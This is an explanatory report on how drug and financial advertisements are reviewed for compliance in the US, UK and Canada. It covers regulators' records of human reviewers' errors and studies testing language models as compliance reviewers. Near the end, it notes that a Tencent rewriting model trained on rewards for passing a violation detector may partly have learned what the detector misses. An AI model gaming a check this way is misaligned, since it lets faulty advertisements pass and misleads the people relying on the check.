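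The comments in a medical, legal and regulatory (MLR) review file reflect how much risk the company will accept as well as what the law requires. A firm that tests a language model against old files might therefore mark it wrong for passing a lawful claim that a cautious lawyer had deleted.

### A named signatory in Britain, an outside board in Canada

British law forbids companies to advertise prescription medicines to the public, so reviewers there mostly check material for health professionals. The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry's code of practice requires a named signatory, normally a UK-registered doctor or pharmacist, to certify each promotional piece.

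The signatory must examine the material in its final form, and nobody may change it afterwards. By signing, signatories certify that they believe the material complies with the code and the law, is not inconsistent with the medicine's official product information, and presents the facts fairly and truthfully. If the company is still using the material after two years, a signatory must certify it again. A separate authority hears complaints under the code, many of them from rival companies.

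An Ostrevan leaflet could go through the same three reviewers in London as in New York, but in London one professional would have to vouch for the whole leaflet. The FDA does not require any individual to do this, and each reviewer in New York may approve only the aspects within their own field.

In Canada, an independent body, the Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board, also reviews advertising aimed at health professionals before companies use it. The company submits the draft with its references, the board sends back objections, and the company revises the draft until the board accepts it. Canadian law does not generally require this review, but the main association of research-based drug companies requires its members to seek the board's clearance. Advertisements to the Canadian public may generally give only a prescription drug's name, price and quantity.

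### When the required words are present

US reviewers must also consider the net impression, the message an audience takes from the whole advertisement. The FDA's advertising regulation includes this principle without using the phrase. A true statement about risks or effectiveness in one part of an advertisement does not correct a misleading statement in another, and misleading pictures or headlines are violations in themselves. The underlying statute also requires the FDA to consider what the words and design suggest together and what the company has left out.

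FDA's February 26, 2026 letter to Novo Nordisk shows how OPDP applies this. It concerned an online video for the diabetes drug Ozempic, in which one actor plays "Ozempic" and another plays the "other GLP-1s", the rival drugs in the same class. A man called Stan reads from cue cards that Ozempic has the most FDA-approved uses in the class for adults with type 2 diabetes. When the rival asks for his turn, Stan tells him that he doesn't have as many, and the rival responds with a bird call.

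OPDP's first objection was that viewers would think every adult with type 2 diabetes could take Ozempic for all of these uses. The heart use applies only to patients who also have established cardiovascular disease, and the kidney use only to those who also have chronic kidney disease. OPDP acknowledged that the full approved uses appeared on screen after the matching voiceover, but held that this text did not correct the impression the voiceover had given.

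The office also thought that the video presented Ozempic as superior to its rivals, although the trials behind the heart and kidney uses had compared it only with placebo. It cited the claims about approved uses, the jingle "There's Only One Ozempic", the shirts and the joke. In its view, the orange shirt associated Ozempic with positive imagery, and the bird call suggested that the other drugs did not deserve serious discussion.

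Before presenting the risks, the video played the jingle again and showed the logo, which viewers would normally take as the end of an advertisement. A line at the top of the screen showed where to find the prescribing information, but OPDP considered this insufficient.

Some of these objections are stronger than others. A reviewer can confirm the facts behind the first in the prescribing information, and could have predicted the last by timing the video. The argument about the shirts and the bird call is more speculative, because OPDP cited no survey of what viewers understood. A company can also contest an untitled letter, which contains the FDA's allegations rather than a court's findings. The letters are good evidence of what OPDP will object to, but weaker evidence of what misleads patients. Tests that use them as an answer key therefore measure how well a human or machine reviewer predicts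 OPDP's objections.

### More letters since September 2025

OPDP sent only five untitled letters in 2024. On September 9, 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum calling for more risk information in drug advertising and stricter enforcement. The same day, the FDA and its parent department announced tougher enforcement, closer oversight of social media and a plan to change the rules for broadcast advertisements, according to Covington's *FDA and HHS Announce New Measures to Curb Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertising* (2025). The Pemazyre letter is also dated September 9.

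Published totals of FDA letters differ because they cover different types of letters and different periods. FDA Law Blog counts well over a hundred warning and untitled letters since September 2025. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) counts more than 40 untitled letters from OPDP across 2025 and 2026. *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)* (Levy and Koblitz, 2026) counts 21 in 2026 as of July 28. At that rate the year would end with about 37, well short of the 50 or more that Sidley and Latham & Watkins projected.

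The lawyers Levy and Koblitz dismissed the two July letters as "filler" to meet whatever internal quotas the FDA might have. One letter concerned claims about the convenience of an inhaled cystic fibrosis drug. If the lawyers are right, some recent letters concern faults that OPDP would once have let pass, and a draft that was safe in 2024 may not be safe now, even though the regulation has not changed. Alternatively, OPDP may have kept the same standard and be pursuing more of the violations it sees.

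A company that receives an untitled letter has 15 working days to respond. It must list its other promotional material with similar claims and explain how it will withdraw that material, so reviewers may have to recheck a whole campaign after one letter. The FDA closes the matter if the response is satisfactory, as it did with a January 2026 letter about Brukinsa. It still sent a separate letter in May about the other Brukinsa advertisement.

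### The plan for broadcast advertisements

A television advertisement can currently omit the brief summary if it gives the major statement and makes "adequate provision" for viewers to obtain the complete labelling. This option dates from 1969, but according to Latham & Watkins it became practical only in 1997, when the FDA explained how to use it. A company can make adequate provision by directing viewers to a website, a free telephone number, a print advertisement and their doctors.

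The FDA plans to stop letting broadcast advertisements omit the full brief summary, which for many drugs runs to several pages. The government's regulatory agenda, updated in the summer of 2026, scheduled a proposed rule for December. The health department calls the present arrangement a loophole that lets companies withhold vital safety information.

In *Coming Soon*, Levy and Wasserstein (2026) expect that the change could effectively ban broadcast drug advertising by making the advertisements too long to afford. The administration denies that it amounts to a ban, according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026), which also quotes drug law experts' concerns that longer warnings could confuse consumers. In July, the consumer group Public Citizen petitioned the FDA to ban all advertising of prescription drugs to consumers, arguing that neither new rules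 nor better enforcement could adequately reduce the harm.

Publishing the proposal would open a public comment period, typically 60 to 90 days, and the FDA would then have to issue a final rule. The agency has not decided whether broadcasters could use a shorter summary than magazines do, how the change would affect social media, or what would happen to campaigns already running. Until a final rule takes effect, reviewers still have to check that a television advertisement gives the major statement properly and tells viewers where to find the rest.

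## How often human reviewers err or disagree: audits and regulators' records

To judge a language model's errors, a firm needs to know how many errors its human reviewers make. FINRA's records are the most direct evidence, because its staff check advertisements that a registered principal has already approved. The UK regulator counts the promotions that firms change or withdraw after it intervenes. Academic researchers have audited drug advertisements after publication.

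### What principals let through

The 24% noncompliance rate that FINRA reported in July 2026 for advertisements filed before first use conceals large differences between kinds of filing.

| Filings, 2023 to 2025 | Number | Noncompliant |
|---|---|---|
| All filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| Filed before first use by firms in their first year | 1,295 | 889 (69%) |
| Filed before first use because they contain certain fund rankings or comparisons | 1,315 | 176 (13%) |
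| All filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Fund advertisements filed after first use | 150,295 | 14,479 (10%) |

First-year firms made 29% of the advance filings but about four-fifths of the noncompliant ones. Without first-year firms, the noncompliance rate for advance filings would be about 6%. Inexperience probably explains part of the difference, but new firms also have to file a wider range of material, while established firms mostly file advertisements for particular products.

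The 10% rate for later filings mostly reflects firms that advertise heavily. The 593 firms that filed anything averaged 299 filings each, but the median was eight.

FINRA calls the 13% fault rate for advertisements with rankings and comparisons relatively low, and cites it as a reason to let firms publish such advertisements before filing them. A principal had approved each of the 176 advertisements that FINRA's staff found faulty, so in the staff's view more than one in eight approvals in this category was a mistake.

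That is the share of *approved* advertisements with a fault, not the share of faults that reviewers miss. Suppose two firms each approve 100 advertisements, and FINRA's staff find a violation in 10 of each firm's 100.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that contained a violation | 100 | 20 |
| Violations corrected before approval | 90 | 10 |
| Advertisements approved with a violation | 10 | 10 |
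| Reviewers' recall | 90% | 50% |

Firm A's reviewers are much better at finding violations, but its copywriters give them much worse drafts. FINRA sees the same 10% from both firms because it never sees the original versions of the corrected drafts. For the same reason, nobody can tell whether a model is better or worse than a principal by comparing the model's recall of, say, 80% with FINRA's 10%. A firm could estimate its reviewers' recall by planting known faults in drafts, or by asking a second team to reread a random sample of the first team's drafts.

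FINRA's rates also don't measure how serious the faults were, because they count purely technical faults, such as a missing link to BrokerCheck, the same as serious ones, such as a promise of steady growth.

FINRA's staff can be wrong too. Firms that answered its earlier requests for comment raised the consistency of its reviews as an issue, and FINRA asks in its July notice whether firms find its review letters "useful, accurate and material". The staff's average time to review an advertisement filed after first use fell from 38 business days in 2023 to 15 in 2025. The noncompliance rates combine three years, so they cannot show whether the faster reviews found more faults or fewer.

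Some of the 10% must therefore be disagreements rather than missed problems. A principal might consider a risk statement prominent enough and a FINRA examiner might not, even if both read it carefully.

### The British count

Authorised UK firms amended or withdrew 19,766 promotions in 2024 after the FCA intervened, up from 10,008 in 2023, according to the FCA's *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025). The FCA does not give the total number of promotions these firms published, so an error rate cannot be calculated from the count.

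The figure also depends heavily on how hard the regulator looks. The FCA's *Annual report 2024/25* gives the figure for 2021 as 573. Worse reviewing alone is very unlikely to explain a 34-fold rise in three years, and the FCA credits new technology with helping it find substandard firms earlier and at scale.

Financial Institutions News reports that a single firm withdrew 6,792 promotions in the third quarter of 2024, about a third of the year's total. Many were old promotions withdrawn as a precaution, so some may have been compliant. The FCA also counts promotions across platforms, so one faulty advertisement on several websites may count several times.

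Of the 2024 total, 9,197 (nearly half) came from 46 claims management companies, which seek compensation for consumers over matters such as car loans or housing in disrepair. Their advertising is subject to FCA rules but does not promote investments. The FCA is still pursuing these companies, which removed or amended 170 misleading advertisements about car finance claims in June 2026, bringing the total since January 2024 to 1,200, according to Actuarial Post's *FCA cracks down on misleading car finance claims adverts*.

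Even when the FCA says how many promotions it reviewed, the numbers can be hard to interpret. Financial Planning Today's *FCA financial promotions interventions double* reports that the FCA reviewed 943 promotions in the second quarter of 2024, but firms amended or withdrew 3,273. The second number may be larger because firms with a fault in one advertisement also withdrew others like it.

The FCA's *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q4* (2025) describes a review of 54 promotions for car finance claims at eight firms. The regulator found breaches at six of the firms, after which firms amended or withdrew 29 promotions, just over half of those reviewed. The rate for ordinary fund advertisements could be far lower, because the FCA had chosen a sector it was already worried about.

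A review that the FCA published in May 2026 examined the reviewers more directly. It sampled promotions that ten authorised firms had approved for businesses the FCA does not authorise, according to the FCA's *Review of financial promotion approvers finds some firms need to raise standards*. Some firms had approved advertisements with unsubstantiated claims, and some had let ordinary investors see promotions meant for professional clients. Others had relied on third-party templates instead of doing proper checks themselves, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA review of financial promotion approvers* (2026). One firm has had to carry out a remediation exercise.

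These findings help explain how human review fails more than they help estimate how often. An approver that works from a template may never check whether the evidence supports the particular claim under review. The FCA had seen cryptoasset firms take a similar shortcut by judging what was acceptable from what the rest of the industry did. It told them to stop because so much industry practice was poor.

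A published promotion may contain a breach that the reviewer never saw, because a client may alter a web page after the approver has cleared it. The FCA commends one approver for using software that detects such changes. Measuring reviewers' errors from published material therefore requires comparing it with the approved version.

### Audits of published drug advertising

OPDP's letters describe individual advertisements and don't give a violation rate. Researchers have estimated one by scoring samples of published advertisements against the FDA's requirements. Three such audits cover advertisements from 2008 to 2014 in journals, in web banners and on mobile phones, so their results don't measure what companies publish now.

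Korenstein, Keyhani and colleagues (2011), in *Adherence of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals to FDA Guidelines*, examined 83 different advertisements from the November 2008 issues of leading US medical journals. They turned the FDA's guidelines into 21 items, each describing a way an advertisement can mislead. At least two of the three investigators scored each advertisement and discussed each item until they agreed.

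The investigators found that 41 advertisements (49%) violated at least one item and only 15 (18%) clearly met them all. One of the violating advertisements, for an advanced lung cancer drug, showed a healthy-looking man who seemed to be windsurfing on the open sea. The investigators could not judge the remaining 27, often because the advertisements gave no references that an outsider could check. Many cited only "data on file", meaning unpublished results held by the company. A reviewer inside the company could have checked those results, so some of the doubtful claims may have been sound.

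The proportion at fault is much lower if one counts items instead of advertisements. The 41 faulty advertisements broke 1.37 items each on average, or about 56 in all. With 83 advertisements and 21 items to check in each, roughly 3% of the checks were breaches, or somewhat more if one excludes items that did not apply. A company whose reviewers got 97% of individual checks right could therefore still publish faults in half of its advertisements.

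None of the 83 advertisements had drawn an FDA warning letter in 2008, although the investigators had studied the letters and tried to be slightly more lenient than the agency. The investigators may have been stricter than they intended. Or the FDA may not have reviewed the advertisements, since its advertising division had a budget of $9 million that year and the industry spent $58 billion on marketing.

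To test their consistency, two of the investigators independently scored a random 5% of the advertisements, or only four or five. They agreed on 90.3% of the ratings, with a kappa of 0.86. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more agreement than chance would produce. Korenstein and colleagues still list the subjectivity of the guidelines and of their own ratings among the study's limitations.

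Adams's (2016) audit of web banners, *Fair Balance and Adequate Provision in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Online Banner Advertisements*, shows more clearly where coders disagree. Adams recorded 68 different banners on popular news, health and general websites in April 2011 and coded them alone after a pilot test. A second researcher coded 17 of them as a check.

| What the two coders looked for | Kappa |
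|---|---|
| Required summaries, statements and links | 1 |
| Facts about benefits and risks, and where they appeared | 0.55 to 0.61 |
| Positive or negative images | 0.59 to 0.61 |

Some of the perfect agreement was easy to achieve, since every banner contained a brief summary and none contained a spoken major statement. But the coders also agreed completely on whether a banner linked to a medication guide, and only about half of the banners did. They were much less consistent in deciding what counted as a separate benefit or risk, or whether a picture was positive. Adams acknowledges that some researchers are uneasy about kappas in this range.

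Whether the banners were balanced depended on the measure. In total, they contained 1,307 facts about risks and 182 about benefits, but almost all the risk facts were inside a small scrolling box. The main part of the banners contained 121 facts about benefits and 15 about risks. Adams concluded that the main part did not achieve fair balance, and observed that earlier audits that counted facts were also more likely to find balance than those that examined presentation.

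The FDA's position on scrolling risk information was unclear. In 2009 it objected to five banners for the migraine drug Treximet because they put the risks in a small box that scrolled automatically, with nothing to draw attention to it. According to Adams, the same design was still common in 2011, and the agency had not acted against it again. A reviewer who passed such a banner had either missed a violation or correctly predicted that the FDA would tolerate it.

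Staff from OPDP and the research institute RTI avoided much of this difficulty by measuring layout. In *Direct-to-Consumer Promotion of Prescription Drugs on Mobile Devices*, Aikin, Sullivan and colleagues (2017) coded screenshots of 51 mobile promotions from 2012 to 2014. Nineteen presented both benefits and risks. Of those 19, 18 put the benefits first, nine used larger type for the benefits, and three used larger type for the risks.

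Two coders checked their consistency on about five promotions and the linked web pages. Kappa was 0.92 for the promotions and 0.83 for the pages. Coders can agree more easily on which text is larger than on whether the difference misleads anyone. Aikin and colleagues said their results raised concerns about fair balance but did not classify individual promotions as violations.

Huhmann and Limbu (2024), in *Fair Balance of Prescription Drug Information*, audited 307 online pharmacies in late 2023, including illegitimate ones. About half gave information about the drugs they sold, and 42% of those presented benefits and risks in a balanced way. The coders agreed on 95% to 98% of the ratings they checked.

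That high agreement does not make 42% a reliable rate of compliance. Coders separately rated the extent of benefit and risk information from 1 to 3, and a site counted as balanced only if the two ratings were equal. A site with extensive warnings and a moderate account of the benefits would fail, although the FDA is usually concerned about the reverse. The FDA also has no specific guidelines for pharmacy websites, and their text does not normally go through a drug company's MLR review.

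### How disagreement limits a model's score

The coders in these audits were researchers with a written scoring scheme. Reviewers at a drug company or a broker know the products better, but they work with broader standards, and their firms differ in how much risk they accept. They could agree with each other more often than the coders did, or less often. For testing a model, it matters whether two people would mark the same faults in the same advertisement, and the audit of banners still comes close to measuring that.

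Suppose two experienced reviewers each flag 10 of the same 100 advertisements, but only five of their choices coincide. They agree on 90 advertisements, because they both flag five and both pass 85. If each had picked 10 at random, they would have agreed on about 82. Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible:

(90 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82) = 0.44

Suppose a model gives the same verdicts as one of these reviewers, and a tester scores it against the other reviewer's verdicts. The model's accuracy is 90%, but its recall and precision are both only 50%. It would look like a poor tool even though it matched an experienced reviewer on every advertisement. To interpret such a score, the tester needs to know how a second person scores against the same verdicts. In this example, a model with 60% recall would have higher recall than the human reviewer.

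Where reviewers nearly always agree, disagreement between them can't explain a model's low score. If two reviewers never differ over whether a required link is present, a model that gets it wrong one time in ten is making mistakes. A single accuracy figure that combines required links with judgements about photographs doesn't separate such mistakes from disagreement between reviewers.

Testers often settle reviewers' disagreements by discussion, as Korenstein and colleagues did. This gives each item a single label, but the label is still a judgement and does not show which cases were close. If testers also keep the reviewers' separate verdicts, anyone can check whether the model's errors fall mainly on the cases where reviewers disagreed.

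A firm could test a model against its own past decisions, which already exist in large numbers, but those decisions include the principals' mistakes. If FINRA's staff would fault 10 of every 100 advertisements that principals approved, a model that correctly flagged those 10 would be scored as raising 10 false alarms, while one that repeated the principals' mistakes would be scored as raising none. To correct for this, the firm could have reviewers who do not know the original decision reread the advertisements on which the model and the principal differ. They could also reread a sample of those on which the two agree, since both may have missed the same fault.

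## Tests on financial and influencer advertising

Purpura and colleagues at Capital One built an artificial test in which language models wrote the faults, the corrections and the answers, rather than using past decisions as the answer key. Their paper describes in detail how an automated reviewer can work through a long list of requirements, but the models they tested as reviewers were very small.

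### Searching the requirements, then judging the draft

An experienced reviewer of the bank's fee-waiver draft would remember which of the 460 requirements deal with account fees. Capital One's system finds them with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The system compares the draft's list, *a*, with each requirement's list, *b*, by calculating the cosine of the angle between them:

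similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. The system ranks the requirements by this score and keeps the top 50, which cuts the number of comparisons by 89%.

The judging model then checks the draft against those 50, one at a time. The compliance officer gets a list of the requirements the draft seems to break, with a reason for each.

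Purpura and colleagues chose a list length of 50 because at that length the search found at least 80% of the relevant requirements for 80% of the drafts. The average recall was 0.89. Before they trained the embedding model on their own material, the list had to contain 88 items to reach the same standard.

The search may be less thorough than 0.89 suggests. To make the answer key, the researchers took the 100 requirements most similar to each draft, according to the untrained embedding model, and asked a larger language model, Llama 3.3 70B, which of them were relevant. Any relevant requirement outside those 100 was left out of the key, so missing it did not lower the search's score. This is a particular concern for omissions, because an advertisement that doesn't mention risk may not look similar to the requirement for risk warnings that it breaks.

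The researchers tested the judging step separately. A language model rewrote a compliant draft so that it broke one chosen requirement, changing as little else as possible. In further requests, the same model explained the violation and confirmed it was there. The researchers then reversed the process to produce a corrected version. Because the faulty and corrected drafts are similar in style and length, a detector can't succeed just by noticing clumsy wording. The final test had 2,162 violations and 2,162 compliant items. Purpura and colleagues don't report having compliance staff check these labels.

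Their best detector was a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its accuracy was 0.665, its precision 0.644 and its recall 0.740, on a test where guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5. These figures imply that it correctly flagged about 1,600 violations and wrongly flagged about 890 compliant items, or 41% of them. Most drafts in the bank's data had only one or two relevant requirements, but some had many more, which raised the average to about ten. With a 41% false alarm rate, a fully compliant draft with ten relevant requirements would attract about four false alarms.

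A violation reaches the compliance officer only if the search keeps the requirement and the judging model then flags the breach. If the errors of the search and the model are independent, the search would pass on about 89 of 100 violations and the model would flag 74% of those, or about 66. The system would find 74 if the search lost only violations that the model would have missed anyway, and 63 if it lost only violations that the model would have caught.

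The model must end each answer in a fixed format so that ordinary software can read the verdict. The best version broke the format about 5% of the time, and the researchers counted every unreadable answer as "no violation". In the test, this could only lower recall and make the model look better at passing compliant drafts. A firm that did the same would mark a requirement as met whenever its software couldn't read the answer. It would be safer to run the check again or send the draft to a person.

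These results are weak evidence about the strongest language models. A 3-billion-parameter model is small enough to run on a laptop, and size mattered a great deal in this study. One version with 1 billion parameters flagged 92% of the violations but also about 92% of the compliant items, so its verdicts were useless for telling them apart. Purpura and colleagues expect larger models to do better than their best one, but they didn't test a large model as a detector. Testing the large Llama model would have proved little, because it had written the reference explanations.

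### Chatbot answers under Chinese rules

*FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models, and financial experts decided the right answers. The researchers, most of whom work at Alibaba, drew up a list of 35 kinds of violation from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents. A language model wrote users' questions about each kind, and various chatbots answered them. Some of the chatbots were versions without safety training, which made non-compliant answers more likely.

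Three experts independently labelled 1,050 exchanges, marking whether the question and the answer each broke the rules. They initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels. After discussion, they changed 108 labels and discarded 30 exchanges they still disagreed on, leaving 1,020. Discarding them made the test cleaner but also easier than real compliance work, where someone has to decide the disputed cases too.

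Dou and colleagues scored each model by F1, which combines precision and recall in a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 lies between precision and recall, closer to the lower of the two. A tool with 80% recall and 47% precision has an F1 of 59%. F1 doesn't count compliant items that a tool correctly passes, so a tool that flags everything can score well if violations are common. The last row of this table shows the F1 of a tool that flags everything, calculated from the share of violations in the test.

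| F1, in % | Users' questions (73% violations) | Chatbots' answers (31% violations) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash | 61.3 | 52.8 |
| FinGuard, a specialised model | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| Flagging everything | 84.3 | 47.2 |

The results on answers are more useful for judging advertising review than the results on questions, because the answers are text that a financial firm would give to a customer. On the answers, GPT-5.1 did clearly better than a tool that flags everything, but far worse than FinGuard, a model with only 8 billion parameters. On the questions, all three general models scored below the tool that flags everything. Capital One's best detector had an F1 of 69% on the bank's test, barely above the 67% that flagging every item would have scored.

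FinGuard had an advantage because Dou and colleagues trained it on almost 500,000 examples from the same process that produced the test. These questions and answers were in the same style and sorted into the same 35 categories. The general models received only the instructions and the list of categories. Part of the 21-point gap may come from FinGuard's familiarity with this kind of test, and a firm's own material would look different.

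The researchers also tested FinGuard on rules that were not in its training data. Experts wrote 100 non-compliant questions based on ten policy documents from new sources. FinGuard's F1 on these was 68.4%, rising to 93.6% after further training on questions generated from the documents. Since every test question was a violation, false alarms were impossible, so these scores mean that FinGuard caught 52 of the 100 before the extra training and 88 after it. The improvement is encouraging for firms whose rules change often. However, the extra training might also have made the model flag more compliant questions, which this test could not detect.

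These are chatbot exchanges, not advertisements. The answers are long, and many of the questions ask for help with money laundering, lending fraud or misuse of data. None of the eleven broad categories is devoted to advertising. The general models' weak scores suggest that they had trouble applying financial rules to a text without special training, but the scores don't measure how often they would misjudge a fund advertisement.

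Inferring a model's skill at one review task from its skill at another is also risky. *FinRiskAtlas* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 33 model configurations on eleven tasks from Chinese financial risk and compliance review, such as extracting facts from a case file and choosing the provision that applies. The average correlation between the configurations' rankings on different tasks was 0.42, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The configuration that ranked first on financial knowledge was up to 18 points behind the top scorer on a single task.

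Zhong and colleagues also tested whether models knew when to ask for more evidence, as advertising reviewers often must. They took 680 moments from 104 completed reviews and hid what happened next from the models. At 583 of these moments, the human reviewer had asked for something, such as a missing document. Models that asked more often were not necessarily better at asking for the right thing. A model reviewing the Larkfield draft, for example, might ask for more information about the fund but never request the records that show a 9% return.

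### Finding hidden advertisements

Unlike a company reviewing its own draft, a regulator looking at social media often doesn't know whether a post is an advertisement, because influencers may praise a product without saying that its maker paid them. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could identify such posts under the Dutch advertising code. They also examined the legal reasons the models gave, which few other studies have done.

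The test used 1,143 English-language Instagram posts by influencers on a Dutch register. Of these, 592 were openly labelled advertisements, 127 were hidden advertisements and 424 were ordinary posts. The researchers deleted labels such as "#ad", so the models had to rely on other clues. They gave the models only the text of each post, without its pictures.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the highest F1, at 93%. GPT-5 nano reached 92%. A simpler program that only weighs which words and phrases appear in a post scored 88%, so the language models' advantage was modest overall. It was larger on 95 posts where the first two experts had disagreed or been unsure. On those posts, the best language model scored 80% and the simple program scored 57%.

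The researchers gave each model three versions of the instructions. One only named the two relevant Dutch codes, another included their full text, and the longest added the official explanatory notes. Adding legal text did not reliably improve detection. As the instructions grew, GPT-5 nano went from catching 87% of hidden advertisements to 79% and then 76%, while Gemini caught between 91% and 93% with all three versions. GPT-5 nano labelled slightly fewer posts as advertisements when the instructions were longer, which raised its precision and lowered its recall.

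*CHASM* (Zheng, Hu et al., 2026) reported much lower scores on 4,992 posts from Rednote, a Chinese social media platform. The posts included pictures and comments, and 12.3% were covert advertisements. The best model without extra training, GPT-4o, had an F1 of 59.7%, with 84% recall and 46% precision. The paper concluded that none of the models it tested was reliable enough for the task.

Much of the difference between the Dutch and Chinese scores comes from the mix of posts. Judging by its figures, GPT-4o correctly passed about 87% of the posts that were not covert advertisements in the Chinese test, and Gemini passed a similar 88% of the ordinary posts in the Dutch test. But 63% of the Dutch posts were advertisements, so there were far fewer ordinary posts that could cause false alarms. A firm that saw only the two F1 scores might wrongly conclude that the Dutch detector was far better.

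### When the verdict is right and the reason is wrong

Two assistants with legal training rated the explanations that Gemini and GPT-5 nano gave for 60 of the Dutch posts. They looked for seven kinds of error, and an explanation could contain several. The table gives the share of explanations with each error. The last two columns are averages calculated from Gui and colleagues' results for each model and set of instructions.

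| Error in the explanation | All explanations | Model had only the codes' names | Model had the codes' text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites no legal provision | 28.6% | 80.0% | 2.9% |
| Cites provisions unclearly | 20.7% | 30.7% | 15.7% |
| Misinterprets a provision | 8.6% | 10.0% | 7.9% |
| Mistakes or overlooks a clue in the post | 7.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| Invents a provision | 2.6% | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Invents content that is not in the post | 2.4% | 2.1% | 2.5% |
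| Reasons towards one verdict and gives the other | 0.2% | 0% | 0.4% |

Supplying the text of the codes almost eliminated missing and invented citations. It made little difference to how often the models misinterpreted a provision or misread the post, for example by mistaking a tagged friend for an advertiser. A compliance department can therefore fix the most common fault by putting the rule in the prompt, but it still has to check the model's interpretation of the rule.

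The rates are rough. The two assistants agreed 89% of the time on the ten posts they both rated, but Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance, was only 0.37. Most of the errors are rare, so two people can agree often just by marking them absent. Gui and colleagues also report that models misread clues in 28.6% of explanations for hidden advertisements, but that figure is 6 of 21 ratings, from one model with one set of instructions. The average for hidden advertisements across both models and all sets of instructions was about 10%.

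A senior legal scholar read four of the explanations closely and compared them to the work of "a rather poorly performing first-year law student". All four cited the article that defines advertising, but none worked through its conditions systematically, and some discussed irrelevant articles. The assistants judged Gemini's explanations more favourably, rating them 3.3 out of 5 for helpfulness when the model had only the names of the codes and 4.4 when it had the text. Gemini's detection hardly changed, so readers may have trusted the longer legal arguments more without getting better verdicts.

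Gui and colleagues' figures imply that some correct verdicts came with faulty explanations, though they do not report how often. When given only the names of the codes, Gemini gave the right verdict on 94% of the openly labelled advertisements. The assistants found a misinterpreted provision in 4 of 23 ratings (17%) of its explanations for such posts. If the sampled posts were typical, about 11% of the explanations would combine a correct verdict with a misinterpreted provision, even if every wrong verdict also came with one.

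The reason a model gives matters more in pre-review than in a count of violations, because the copywriter acts on it. Suppose a model correctly flags the Larkfield draft but explains that fund advertisements may never quote past performance. A test that counts only verdicts would score the model as correct. The copywriter would then delete the return instead of correcting it to 9% and adding the standardized returns and costs. The same mistake would lead the model to flag the next compliant advertisement that quotes a return.

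Capital One's accuracy figure has this weakness because it depends only on the final "True" or "False". Purpura and colleagues also compared the model's reasons with reference explanations using BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 based on shared word sequences. The best detector scored 0.08, which is very low, but a sound reason in different words would also score low, so BLEU can't be used to tell whether the reasons were good.

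The reasons were still useful in training. The 3-billion-parameter model had an accuracy of 0.547 when the researchers rewarded it for correct verdicts and readable answers. Accuracy rose to 0.665 when they replaced the reward for correct verdicts with one for resembling the reference explanations. Purpura and colleagues suspect that a written explanation gives the model more to learn from than a single word does.

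A tester can get closer to checking a model's reasons by requiring it to name the type of violation. *BLM-Guard* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with advertisements on a Chinese short-video platform. Its specially trained model scored 96.2% when either the general risk or the exact violation type had to be right, and 91.4% when both did, so it got only one of the two right in about 5% of cases. Neither score measures whether the model pointed to the right words in the advertisement.

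### Tests on real advertisements

No published study appears to have tested a late-2026 model on real financial advertisements labelled by compliance staff. Banks and software companies may have run such tests privately. The closest published work comes from Chinese advertising platforms, which check other companies' advertisements against the platforms' own policies.

Professional moderators labelled some of the videos in Yang and colleagues' test. The violations included exaggerated claims about income, which are also common in investment promotion. The best model without special training had an F1 of 80%, compared with 97% for the specially trained model. The researchers compared only fairly small, freely available models. They also chose many of the compliant videos for being popular and drawing few complaints, which probably made them easier to pass than borderline videos.

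*ARGUS* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on advertisements from the Chinese technology company Tencent. GPT-4o, without special training, caught 61% of violations of the platform's established policies, and 49% of its flags were correct. A specially trained model with 8 billion parameters caught 84%, and 83% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to what general models can do now.

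The study is more informative about policy changes. Ji and colleagues looked at five new policies, including restrictions on tutoring advertisements that exploit parents' anxiety. A model trained only on old decisions caught 44% of violations of the new policies. Training it on a small set of new examples raised this to 75%, but its recall on the old policies fell from 86% to 43%.

To solve this, they reconsidered the old labels. They used one model to generate arguments that an old advertisement broke the new policy, a second to generate arguments in its defence, and a third to decide between them using the policy and some labelled examples. One advertisement promised to teach six years of primary school mathematics in 15 days. The defence described this as a rhetorical device, but the third model classified it as a violation. After training on the revised labels, the detector caught 84%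 of violations under both the old and the new policies. A US broker-dealer with a specially trained detector would face a similar problem in February 2027, when target returns, which its past reviewers had always struck out, become permissible under certain conditions.

Tencent also tested the detector on a small share of its live traffic, with human experts checking the results. Compared with the older system, which was also a trained model of the same size, the rate of violations that got through fell from 1.42% to 0.92%, and the share of advertisements handled without a person rose from 68.5% to 76.2%. The trial didn't compare the detector with human reviewers. These rates also aren't enough to calculate the detector's recall, because the researchers don't say how many violations advertisers submitted.

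Another Tencent team (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested in *R^3* whether models can repair a rejected video advertisement. They asked Gemini 3 Flash to rewrite the offending sentences, then ran the result through the platform's own violation detector. The rewritten text passed in 97% of cases involving superlatives, but in only 66% of those involving misleading exaggeration. A model can fix a superlative by removing a word like "best", but an exaggeration may run through the whole script. The team's own model passed in 76% of the exaggeration cases. However, it was trained with rewards for passing the same detector, so it may partly have learned what the detector misses.

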